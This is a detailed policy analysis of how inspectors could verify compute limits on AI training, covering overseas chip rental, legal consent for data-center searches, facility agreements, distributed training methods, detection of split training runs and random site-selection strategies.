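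Most of the rented capacity that outsiders can locate is in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added from January to October 2026 at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam. Of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, 94% is at three Johor sites, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres. Epoch AI tracks large sites, so this figure would not include smaller rentals elsewhere. If Malaysia agreed, inspectors could cover most of the known capacity in a few visits. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Those disclosures could provide a check on the hosts' own records.

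The rule, or at least the political pressure behind it, seems to have affected some plans already. In early November, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

Whether the government will enforce the rule consistently is less clear. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The result depends heavily on how many licenses BIS grants, how it interprets the recommender exemption and how much capacity reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries. Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Bridge in Malaysia.

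Politics adds to the doubt. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and WilmerHale takes that statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. A week after the rule's release, according to ChinaTalk, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during an unresolved scandal over chip diversion and espionage. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether the Commerce Department will now use its powers.

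### Whose consent an inspector needs

Customer files can link an account to a company, but counting chips or testing servers requires entering the data center. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches, so government inspectors generally need a warrant or the consent of someone with authority over the place.

An owner does not always have that authority. The Supreme Court decided in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord could not consent to a search of a house he had rented out, and in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the Court accepted consent from a person who shares access to a place or control over it. These were criminal cases about homes and hotel rooms, so it is uncertain how they apply to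 rented servers, but they suggest how to divide authority in B's hall.

| What inspectors want | Who can probably consent | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Building, electricity meters and cable entry points | Landlord C | B, if the readings reveal its business |
| Hall, racks and serial numbers | Host B, with C admitting the inspectors to the building | Tenants whose contracts restrict visitors |
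| Allocation map, invoices and customer files | Host B, if statutes and contracts allow it | D and the other tenants |
| D's job logs, code and weights | Developer D | D's partners and customers, if the files contain their data |

A bare-metal server resembles a hotel room. The cloud provider owns it and can remove it for repair, but only the developer has the login. The provider's consent might therefore let an inspector check the serial number but not copy the disk. Under a managed service, the provider runs the work with its own software and can access more of the data, so there is a better argument that the provider shares control.

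If C or B refuses, the inspectors can ask a judge for a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required warrants for workplace safety inspections, but allowed judges to issue them under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that a particular company had broken the law. Such warrants would suit a system that selects data centers at random. Businesses in a few closely regulated industries have less protection from warrantless inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court named only four of these industries (alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards), so a legislature could not be sure that courts would add data centers.

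B's position is close to that of the hotels in *Patel*. Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and punished owners who refused. The Court struck the rule down because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. A law that required B to hand over its tenant list on the spot would have the same weakness. Review would take time, but the delay would do little harm if B and D had to preserve their records from the moment of notice.

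D has less protection for records that B creates. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court found that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's records of his account. It made an exception for a week or more of phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The same year, a federal appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search when it collected readings from meters that recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings reveal what happens inside a home. The court found the search reasonable because the city was managing its power supply, not looking for crimes.

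Readings from D's racks would reveal much more about the work inside, though a data hall does not have a home's special protection. Inspectors would have a stronger legal position if they asked B for readings it already keeps for its own purposes than if they installed a meter to watch D. They could avoid most of the uncertainty by getting D's consent to the meter in advance.

### What contracts and privacy law allow the host to share

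B might be willing to help but legally unable to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from voluntarily giving the government a customer's records unless the customer consents or another exception applies, such as an emergency. The government can use a subpoena to get basic details, such as the customer's name and payment method, and a court order to get more detailed records. It generally needs a warrant to get the contents of the customer's stored data. The law's definition seems to cover a neocloud that rents to anyone who can pay, although Congress wrote it long before anyone rented AI chips. B's managers could therefore break the law by emailing D's usage records to a government inspector without D's consent or a legal order.

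In cloud contracts, the host typically also promises not to look at or disclose a customer's content except to run the service or comply with the law. It often promises to warn the customer about government demands if it legally can. A contract cannot override a statute or a warrant, so these promises matter most when an inspection is voluntary. In that case, D or any other tenant whose information B revealed could sue B for breach of contract.

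The warning clause could also defeat an inspection. If B told D about a demand two days before anyone ordered D to preserve its files, D could delete them. This is another reason to notify both companies at the same time.

A simple solution is a clause in the rental contract in which D agrees that B may give a named authority its allocation records, invoices and power readings, and that inspectors may test its servers under agreed conditions. Large contracts, such as Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google, run for many years, so a host might wait a long time to add this clause at renewal. A government that wanted the clause sooner would need to require it by law.

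The operator of the foreign site has no contract with D and can enforce only what E has promised, so E would have to obtain the same consent from D and pass it on to the operator. The law of the country where the chips are would govern entry, and an American warrant would not normally authorize a search there.

### Protecting the tenants who are not under inspection

B's other tenants might include a drug company, a trading firm and a rival AI developer. In the month from the earlier example, they used 24% of the hall's chip-hours, the equivalent of 1,500 servers. An inspector interested only in D could learn a good deal about them by accident:

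- The allocation map shows who they are and how many chips they rent.
- Power readings may show when the rival developer is training a model, and a sudden drop may suggest that it has finished.
- A tap on a shared cable records other tenants' traffic, possibly including patients' or customers' personal data.
- Photographs can capture labels, network connections and security equipment.

Some tests would also interrupt the other tenants' work. To look for dummy chips, the inspectors might test 36 of the hall's 6,250 servers at random, and about nine of those would belong to other tenants.

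It is better to draw the sample from all the servers, including these tenants' machines, and limit what the inspectors learn from each one. If the inspectors left these machines out, B could put all 500 dummy servers in racks assigned to the trading firm, and the test would never find them.

B could give the inspectors an allocation map with codes in place of the other tenants' names, along with a hash of the full version. The inspectors could still add up the hours. An auditor bound to secrecy would then compare the real names with a list of D's subsidiaries, resellers and data suppliers, and would tell the inspectors only whether any matched. Since D might leave a shell company off the list, the auditor should also check who owns each large tenant and who pays its bills.

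Few tenants would be large enough to need this closer look. Reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization. The other tenants used 8.64 million in total, so at most one of them could have reached the threshold in that month. Smaller tenants could keep their codes unless their hours over several months approached the threshold or their machines had an unexplained connection to D's.

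B can hide other tenants' information in the hall by covering labels and screens, and by keeping the cages around their equipment closed until the inspectors choose a server inside one. If the chosen server is in use, B could put a tamper-evident seal on it and wait for the tenant's next maintenance break, or move the tenant's work to a spare. Waiting gives a dishonest host time to interfere with the machine, so the agreement should set a short limit on the wait, perhaps 24 hours.

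Instruments can also report less than they measure. A computer at the site could compare the power readings for each row with the allocation map and send the inspectors only a list of the rows that did not match. The raw readings would stay with B. If a row belonging to the trading firm did not match, B would have a chance to explain before the auditor saw that row's readings. Cankaya's network tap similarly sends the inspectors only hashes of the traffic.

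These measures somewhat reduce the inspectors' independence. A computer that reports only "match" or "no match" could be running altered software, so the inspectors would have to bring the computer themselves or test it with known cases. B would also want to confirm that the computer could not transmit anything except that result. Both sides could inspect it before the visit and then seal it.

The parties also need to decide what happens if inspectors of D find evidence that another tenant has broken a rule. If inspectors could use anything they saw, every tenant would in effect be under inspection whenever D was, without notice or consent. If they had to ignore it, D could hide a training run under a friendly tenant's account. A reasonable compromise would let the inspectors report the tenant's code and the nature of the problem to the authority, which would have to open a separate inquiry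 with its own notice and, if necessary, warrant.

### A sketch of a three-party facility agreement

Chemical inspectors settle many such questions through facility agreements and managed access. The following sketch, which does not reproduce any existing document, shows how an agreement for B's hall might divide the duties among the three companies. Each company would make its commitments to the inspecting authority.

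| Subject | Landlord C | Host B | Developer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Admits inspectors to the building and shows them every room that B leases | Escorts them in the hall and opens any row they select | Consents in advance to visits to its rows |
| On receiving notice | Preserves its meter readings | Stops deletion and sends hashes of its allocation map, customer files, and power and network readings | Stops deletion of job logs, code and saved weights |
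| Customer identity | Confirms which rooms B leases | Provides D's contract and a coded list of other tenants | Lists its subsidiaries, resellers and data suppliers |
| Tests | Allows a meter on the hall's power supply | Prepares the sampled servers for testing | Declares its workloads, pauses sampled servers and supports replay |
| Secrets | Keeps other lessees' rooms closed | Masks other tenants' labels and keeps raw readings on site | Supplies code and weights only to trusted machines on site |
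| If it refuses a request | Offers other evidence, such as floor plans | Offers other evidence, such as maintenance records | Offers other evidence, such as a replay of a different segment |

The agreement would also set time limits, such as two hours for entry and four hours for D to pause its work on a server. If a company refused a request and offered no alternative within the time limit, the inspectors would record the refusal in their report. The authority might still need a warrant, as with the chemical agreements.

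D could leave before the agreement had much effect. A tenant like Anthropic at SpaceX's Colossus site can largely cancel on 90 days' notice, and the next tenant would not have signed the agreement. B and C could therefore sign a permanent agreement for the building, with a standard annex that each large tenant would have to accept to rent there. D would have to preserve and explain its records for a fixed period after returning the machines, as the US chemical rules require of a company that has sold its plant.

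Smaller tenants would need only a short contract clause saying that inspectors may occasionally count and test the machines they rent. Some might prefer a host without such a clause, and if the rule applied only to B, B would lose those customers to hosts that the authority never visits. The rule would therefore have to apply to every host above a certain size.

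## Training spread over several sites, and which of them to visit

Even if every large host had to admit inspectors, each visit would cover only one building, and developer D can train a single model across several. Inspectors in neocloud B's hall might see 30% of a training run while the rest ran at hyperscaler A and at reseller E's foreign supplier. Their chance of finding the connection depends on how the sites work together, since some methods need dedicated cables between buildings and others need little more than a household internet connection.

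*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) argues for distinguishing multi-data-center training, which typically involves one company and a few large sites, from decentralized training, which pools many small sites or individual machines, often with different owners. D's arrangement is multi-data-center training, but a company trying to avoid inspections could borrow techniques from decentralized projects.

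### Four ways to split the work

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which is a set of small adjustments to the model's weights. In synchronized training between linked campuses, every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites average their gradients before starting the next step, so their copies stay identical. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

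Epoch AI also worked out an example of a far larger run, which would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites near American gas power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would synchronize after every step, which would slow training by at most 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. A company might choose this design simply because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity, so inspectors should not treat a multi-site run as suspicious in itself.

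Low-communication methods let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. The best-known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers introduced in 2023. All the sites start from the same weights, and each trains on different data for a fixed number of steps. Each site then calculates how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these changes:

average change = (1 ÷ number of sites) × sum over all sites of (weights at last exchange − weights now)

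The sites update the shared weights with the average of their changes, and every site continues training from the updated weights. Each update also carries over some momentum from earlier updates, which produces a much better model than simple averaging. However, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation.

DiLoCo usually needs enough memory at each site for a full copy of the model. Smaller sites can instead hold a few of the model's layers each and pass their intermediate results along. Pluralis Research, a decentralized training company, trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, compressing the intermediate results by up to 100 times.

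A developer can also run different stages of a model's development at different hosts. D might do the initial training at A, then use B for reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes many attempted answers, a program scores them, and some of the chips adjust the weights to favor the better ones. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, in which the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning. The machines that wrote the answers used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights.

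This division makes inspection harder because writing answers is inference. A power test at a site that only wrote answers could correctly indicate inference even though the work was part of training. Inspectors would need D's ledger to see where the answers went next, and they could check the ledger by looking for the matching files at the site that adjusted the weights.

Finally, one host can take over a half-trained model from another. D saves the model at A, copies it to B and continues from the same point. Lucid Computing estimates 8 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, because the chips store other values along with the weights. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need a file of roughly 8 to 16 terabytes, which would take two to four hours to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

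### How much data the sites exchange

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights or gradients of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. If each training step takes 20 seconds, each site would send the average traffic shown in the table and receive about the same amount.

| Method | Data sent each time | Interval | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized training | 2 terabytes | Every step (20 seconds) | 0.8 terabits a second |
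| Low-communication training | 2 terabytes | Every 100 steps (33 minutes) | 8 gigabits a second |
| Low-communication training with 150-fold compression | 13 gigabytes | Every 100 steps | 53 megabits a second |
| Handing over a half-trained model | 8 to 16 terabytes | Once | 10 gigabits a second for two to four hours |

Synchronized training needs a faster connection than its average traffic suggests, because the chips may have to wait while the sites exchange data. To limit the delay to one second per step, or 5%, the connection would have to carry 16 terabits a second. That requires dedicated fiber, which landlord C would probably know about because the cables enter its building. Inspectors could identify such campuses from fiber contracts before visiting.

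Low-communication training is much harder to spot. According to Lucid Computing, a rack of 72 modern Nvidia chips serving text at full speed receives up to about 6 megabytes a second. At that rate, 30,000 chips would receive 20 gigabits a second, more than twice the uncompressed traffic of the training run in the table. D's older H100s would handle fewer requests, but B's hall could still receive as much data from customers as it would from another training site.

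The destination of the traffic is more informative than its volume. Training traffic goes back and forth between D's own machines, while customers' requests come from many addresses. Training traffic is also roughly equal in both directions, whereas a site serving text usually receives more than it sends. These signs don't prove that D is training across sites, since it might have other reasons to copy data between them, but they would justify asking D for an explanation.

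The timing of traffic might also help, because Seferis and Fist expect sites to exchange updates at regular intervals, which would leave a recognizable pattern. However, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step, so the traffic is nearly constant. A host that looked for a large transfer every half hour would miss this kind of training.

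Compression reduces the traffic further. The 53 megabits a second in the table is slightly below the average upload speed of an American home connection, which was 57 megabits a second in April 2026 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Rahman also notes that a developer could disguise the traffic with irregular pauses or route it through intermediaries, and therefore rates monitoring by internet providers as having very little value against deliberate evasion.

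### The largest runs so far

The best-documented training runs vary widely in size. Large companies have published less about their commercial models than decentralized projects have about much smaller ones.

| Run | Sites and connection | Size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, Google | Several nearby buildings, synchronized | Google has not published it | Google released the model commercially |
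| Nvidia's test, 2025 | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | 340 billion parameters | Showed that training over this distance was possible |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | Four US regions, at 2 to 5 gigabits a second | 12 billion parameters | More than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Separate participants over the internet | 72.7 billion parameters, 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Chips spent 94.5% of the time computing |
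| INTELLECT-1 | Separate participants over the internet | 10 billion parameters, 6 × 10²² FLOP | Sites trained for about 38 minutes, then took 7 minutes to synchronize |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that models trained with Google's method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventionally trained models. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second. The accompanying technical paper compares quality only for models with up to 9 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a trillion.

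Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Rahman describes it as the largest published run using this family of methods, and says it matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, with far fewer training tokens. Its roughly 146-fold compression caused almost no loss of quality.

The number of sites matters more. Epoch AI infers from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. By naive extrapolation, it estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one. In Rahman's model of the process, divergence between many copies is also the largest loss in most runs, but Rahman assumes that larger models suffer less from it. D, with a handful of large sites, would probably lose less than a third of its compute.

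Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, although their largest runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, catching up would take another five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks these projects can solve the technical problems but doubts that they can gather enough chips. This gives little reassurance about D, which already rents 100,000 chips and only has to connect them.

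### Why a threshold for each site fails

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, D's chips at A would perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, those at B 3.1 × 10²⁵, and those it rents through E 1.0 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.04 × 10²⁶. If D used all of them to train one model, an inspector who applied the legal threshold to each site separately would not notice that D had crossed it.

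The same problem affects the unexplained time in hosts' records. The balance for B's hall left 8% of its chip-hours unexplained, enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Three such halls would have enough unexplained time for a run above the AI Act's threshold, and about 24 would have enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. A hidden run across 24 halls would waste some of that compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for eight sites extends to 24, the run would be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site, which is still enough to train a very large model.

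Training this way would require control of the unexplained chips in all 24 halls, and so probably the help of several hosts. But a verifier could not rule it out by checking the halls separately. To keep the total below 10²⁵ FLOP a month, each hall would have to reduce its unexplained share from 8% to about 0.8%, and repairs, restarts and mismatched clocks could easily leave more than that unexplained. It would be more practical to add up the unexplained time over all the halls and then investigate the largest blocks, especially any with traffic between them.

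### Detecting compute structuring

Ansari compares compute structuring to the money-laundering technique of splitting large transactions to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist identify three forms. Sequential structuring passes a partly trained model from one account or host to the next. In parallel structuring, several accounts or hosts train the same model together. Masking disguises training as another workload, such as inference or a weather simulation.

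In Seferis and Fist's detection method, the host first compares each job's total operations, speed and traffic between machines with a threshold for each. It classifies a job that exceeds all three thresholds as training, and one that exceeds only one or two as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one, because several small jobs may add up to a large run. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest a threshold of 10²⁴.

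The next step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs across all its hosts. For each period, the method combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. It recommends an inspection if their combined computation exceeds the legal limit, or if their combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within about three years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that speed is that of about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilization.

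The method's main strength is that masking cannot reduce the work that training requires. D could add fake customer traffic to a training job, but the job would still use just as many operations and so exceed the threshold.

The method depends on correct customer names, and a wrong one can make it underestimate the size of a run. Suppose D trains a model at A in June, continues at B in July and finishes on E's chips in August, using all its chips at each. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the foreign operator reports the August job under E's name, the total recorded for D falls to 9.3 × 10²⁵, just under the limit. The method would still flag D for its speed.

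Speed is also a poor test for a company like D, whose ordinary work would use more than 2,600 chips almost all the time. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because few companies can afford frontier training. Their method would be better at finding a large customer that nobody had noticed than at deciding whether a known developer had broken a rule.

They also acknowledge that the method could fail completely in one case. Some models consist of many "experts", parts that each handle some of the input. A developer might train the experts separately at different hosts, with almost no data passing between them until the end, and then combine them with a short period of further training. Researchers have tried this only on models much smaller than frontier models. Inspectors would have to look for the final stage, when all the experts arrive at one site.

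A ledger could make sequential structuring easier to detect. D would record hashes of the starting and final weights for every training job. Each job should begin from either newly created weights or the recorded final weights of an earlier job. If a job at B began from weights with no recorded origin, D would have to explain where they came from. The inspectors could then add up the whole chain of jobs, however many hosts or months it covered.

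### Drawing sites at random

Inspectors cannot visit every site, so how they choose sites matters. Suppose a country has 40 declared sites, and D uses five of them: three campuses that belong to A, the hall that belongs to B and, for now, the foreign site behind E, which has agreed to take part. The inspectors have four teams and send each to a different site, chosen at random.

The chance that they miss D completely is the number of ways to choose four of the 35 sites that D does not use, divided by the number of ways to choose four of all 40:

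52,360 ÷ 91,390 = 57%

They therefore have a 43% chance of reaching at least one of D's sites, but only a 7% chance of reaching two or more.

Visiting two sites is far more useful than visiting one. Inspectors at a single site can count the chips and look for signs of training, but they have to rely on D for the size of the whole run. If they visit a second site, they can also compare both ends of the connection. For example, if A's network counters show 2 terabytes leaving for B at 3:00 p.m., B's counters should show the same amount arriving. The inspectors could also ask D for the shared weights at both sites after a particular exchange and check that the hashes match.

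Choosing sites at random also gives every host a reason to keep accurate records. Inspectors do not need to know who the tenants are, so they might discover a large customer that was missing from every list of AI developers.

### Drawing developers or declared runs

The inspectors could instead pick developers at random and then visit their sites. Suppose the register lists eight large developers, and the inspectors pick two and visit two sites used by each. Developer D has a 25% chance of being picked, and if it is, the inspectors see two of its sites.

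On average, both methods send half a visit per round to D. Drawing developers concentrates the visits, so D faces fewer inspections but has a harder time deceiving the inspectors in each one. If the inspectors made a fresh draw every three months, drawing developers would give them a 68% chance of comparing two of D's sites in the same round at least once a year. Drawing four sites would give them a 25% chance. The draw needs to be fresh because D could otherwise stop worrying about inspections for the rest of the year once it had been inspected.

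The inspectors should choose which of D's sites to visit from its hosts' customer records as well as D's own list, because D could leave out the site where it was doing undeclared work. This method would still miss a developer that was not on the register.

A third option is to pick a declared training run at random and visit all its sites at once. Suppose developers have declared ten large runs, each at four sites, and two belong to D. The inspectors would have a 20% chance of selecting one of D's runs. They could then check whether the chip-hours at the four sites add up to the declared total, whether the exchanges between the sites match, and whether each part of a replay starts from weights saved at the right site.

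This is the best test of a declaration, but it never selects a run that D has not declared. If D's two declared runs used only A's campuses and B's hall, the inspectors would never visit E's supplier, even if D was training a secret model there. They would discover the secret model only if the records at A or B led them to it.

A combination may work better, in which the inspectors send two teams to randomly chosen sites and hold two in reserve. The first teams would check the allocation maps on arrival, and the reserve teams would then go straight to other sites used by the same large tenants. The chance of finding D at one of the first two sites is 24%. If the two sites had different large developers, one reserve team could follow up on each.

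| What inspectors draw | How they use four teams | Chance of visiting at least one of D's sites | Chance of visiting at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Four of 40 sites | 43% | 7% |
| Developers | Two of eight developers, two sites each | 25% | 25% |
| Declared runs | One of ten runs, at all four of its sites | 20% | 20% |
| Sites, with follow-up visits | Two of 40 sites, then two linked by a tenant | 24% | 24% |

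The follow-up method gives almost the same chances as drawing developers and does not need a complete register. However, it requires hosts that can identify their large tenants within hours, and legal permission to enter the next site on the same day. If either were missing, the reserve teams would arrive after D had learned of the inspection, and drawing developers would be safer.

### Small sites

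A list of 40 large sites could leave out important ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Smaller sites could train one over a longer period. At 40% utilization, eight sites with 1,000 H100s each would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

Past thresholds would not have covered such sites. Under US Executive Order 14110, companies had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. B's 50,000 H100s can together perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations a second, so even B's whole hall would have been just below the threshold.

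Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested a much stricter rule that would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. In Rahman's simulation, a developer with 34 clusters just below this limit, using $31 million of hardware, could do the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training in about two years. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

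These estimates depend on extrapolation, because Rahman based the efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh data and that nobody discovers the operation for two years. Even so, it suggests that very small sites could undermine a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but that evading a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP this way would be far more expensive.

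Rahman proposes counting memory as well as computing power. Older chips such as Nvidia's A100 have a lot of memory for their speed, so a developer using them can fit a larger model into a site without crossing a threshold based on speed. A limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would reduce the largest model that fits into an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model.

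Sending inspectors to thousands of small sites would be impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for data centers, because relatively few companies make advanced chips. If a manufacturer's records showed that a distributor had sold 8,000 H100s to a dozen unfamiliar companies, inspectors could ask where the chips had gone. They might then reserve one of their four teams for small sites and favor sites with more chips when assigning the other three.

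*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accounting for known data centers from ruling out hidden ones or scattered collections of chips. Random visits to declared sites help only with the first task. For the second, the paper suggests whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. Rahman expects whistleblowers to be especially useful against distributed training, because an operation with hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair its machines. Rahman thinks they would be much less effective against a government that is breaking an agreement.

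Some critics think distributed training makes the approach unworkable. Ansari describes the scholar Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computing in general. That seems too pessimistic for the largest models, since they need specialized, expensive chips. The objection is stronger against lower thresholds, which would bring many more ordinary chip users under the rules.

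### Yearly caps and sites abroad

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's cap for its less sensitive sites, a country with 40 data centers would receive five inspections a year. Inspectors who visited five different sites at random would have a 51% chance of reaching at least one of D's sites and an 11% chance of reaching two or more. But a training run might last only three months. If just one visit fell within that period, it would have a 12.5% chance of reaching one of D's sites.

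An annual cap on inspections could also prevent coordinated visits, because one round at four sites would use up most of the year's allowance. The rules could count a round as one inspection if all the visits concern the same developer and take place within, say, 48 hours. If the rules also limited how long the teams could stay, the cap would still serve its purpose of limiting the burden on industry.

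Caps on visits to individual sites cause a different problem. If a site could receive only two routine visits a year and had both by June, D would know that it could use the site without another routine inspection until January. The inspectors could keep a few extra visits for sites that had reached their cap. Those visits would need to be random, so that D could not rule out a third visit that year.

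If the operator of the foreign site withdrew its consent, inspectors could visit 39 sites, four of them D's. The chance that four teams would reach at least one of D's sites would fall from 43% to 36%. More importantly, D could move any work it wanted to hide to the site that inspectors could not enter.

A partner government's inspectors could visit the foreign site on the same day, if the two governments had agreed on a common procedure and could share the results. Otherwise, domestic inspectors would have to rely on evidence at home, such as the traffic between A and the foreign site, D's contract with E and the weights that D brought back.

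When this evidence is missing, the rules could count the foreign chips as having worked on the run at full speed. D's 10,000 H100s abroad would then add 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, based on their peak 16-bit rate. D could reduce the figure by providing records from the operator or supporting a replay. This would give D a commercial reason to choose foreign hosts that cooperate, but it would also penalize D when a foreign government blocked the evidence.

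### Tenants that move after notice

Low-communication training makes it easier to remove a site from a run before inspectors arrive. In a conventional synchronized run, losing one site would stop the others until the developer reorganized the work. Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed their method to avoid this. Each site trains independently, and a central program combines whatever updates arrive, without waiting for missing sites. A site that returns receives the current weights and continues.

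D could use the same feature to hide the run. Given 120 hours' notice of a visit to B, it could disconnect B from the run, switch B's machines to serving customers and continue training at its other sites. B has 30% of D's chips, so D would lose only about a day and a half of training in five days without B. Moving the whole run would be harder, because D would need enough free chips elsewhere.

Sites can also join a run temporarily. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model with four groups of chips and added up to 12 more for parts of the run. The extra chips cut the training time by up to 38%, with little effect on quality. D would therefore have to declare each site in a run, the dates on which it took part and the number of chips it contributed.

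Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across a suspected network for this reason. Inspectors who cannot visit every site at once can still preserve the evidence at all of them. Each time a round began, they could order all 40 hosts to stop deleting records, but tell only the four chosen for a visit that a team was coming. The other hosts would pay a little for storage. D would learn that a round had begun, but not which of its sites, if any, the inspectors would visit.

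The chosen sites would still need some notice to arrange access, and their tenants might find out about the visit. Inspectors could compare each site's power and network readings before and after the notice. If D's traffic between A and B stopped within an hour of the notice to B, D would have to explain why.

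## Whether to inspect the developer, the host or both

An authority that wants such an explanation has to decide which company to ask first. In a host-first system, inspectors start with the companies that run the chips, and question a developer only if the hosts' records raise concerns. In a developer-first system, they start with the developer's logs, code and staff, and visit a data center only to settle a doubt. In a combined system, both companies have to provide records from the start, and inspectors compare the two sets.

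Few advocates want to inspect only the developer or only the host. Heim and colleagues describe oversight through hosts as a complement to rules for developers, and a 2026 proposal to place inspectors inside AI companies also relies on chip makers' sales records. Advocates disagree mostly about where to send most of the inspectors and which company should be penalized when evidence is missing.

### Starting with the hosts

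Chips are easier to count than research projects, and a handful of companies own most of them. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for the companies that rent them out. As securers, hosts protect the models and data on their machines from theft. As record keepers, they record who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a job is a large training run. As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers that break the rules. Banks already do similar work to help governments stop money laundering, and airlines have to verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases.

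The main advantage of inspecting hosts is that each one usually serves several AI companies, so a regulator can learn about many developers from a few sources. A host can also identify the customers that matter without looking at their work, because the chips and hours a customer reserved limit how much it could have computed. In neocloud B's hall, a tenant with fewer than about 3,900 H100s could not reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, even at the peak rate. B could rule out that tenant for the month from billing data alone, but it would have to add up the tenant's use over longer periods.

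Hosts can also act quickly. An inspector in developer D's office can report a forbidden training run, but hyperscaler A can stop it by withdrawing the machines. Heim and colleagues suggest pausing a run that exceeds the compute a regulator has approved. When they wrote, no US law explicitly let the government require such a pause, even for a foreign customer that might later misuse its model. Withdrawing machines could also affect more than the forbidden run, because a developer that uses one shared pool of chips for research and for serving customers, as Anthropic does, might have to interrupt its customers' work to make up for the loss.

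In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves, which would suit a host-first system. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories that make them. They would then keep track of the chips with security cameras or a feature built into the chips. With this feature, a chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer took would set an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. However, anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could fake its location.

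Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centers, partly because such sites may be hard to detect and partly because chips are closer to the activity that governments want to regulate. Another advantage is that the count of rented chips stays correct when the tenant changes. But a chip's location does not show who is using it, so inspectors would still need B's customer records.

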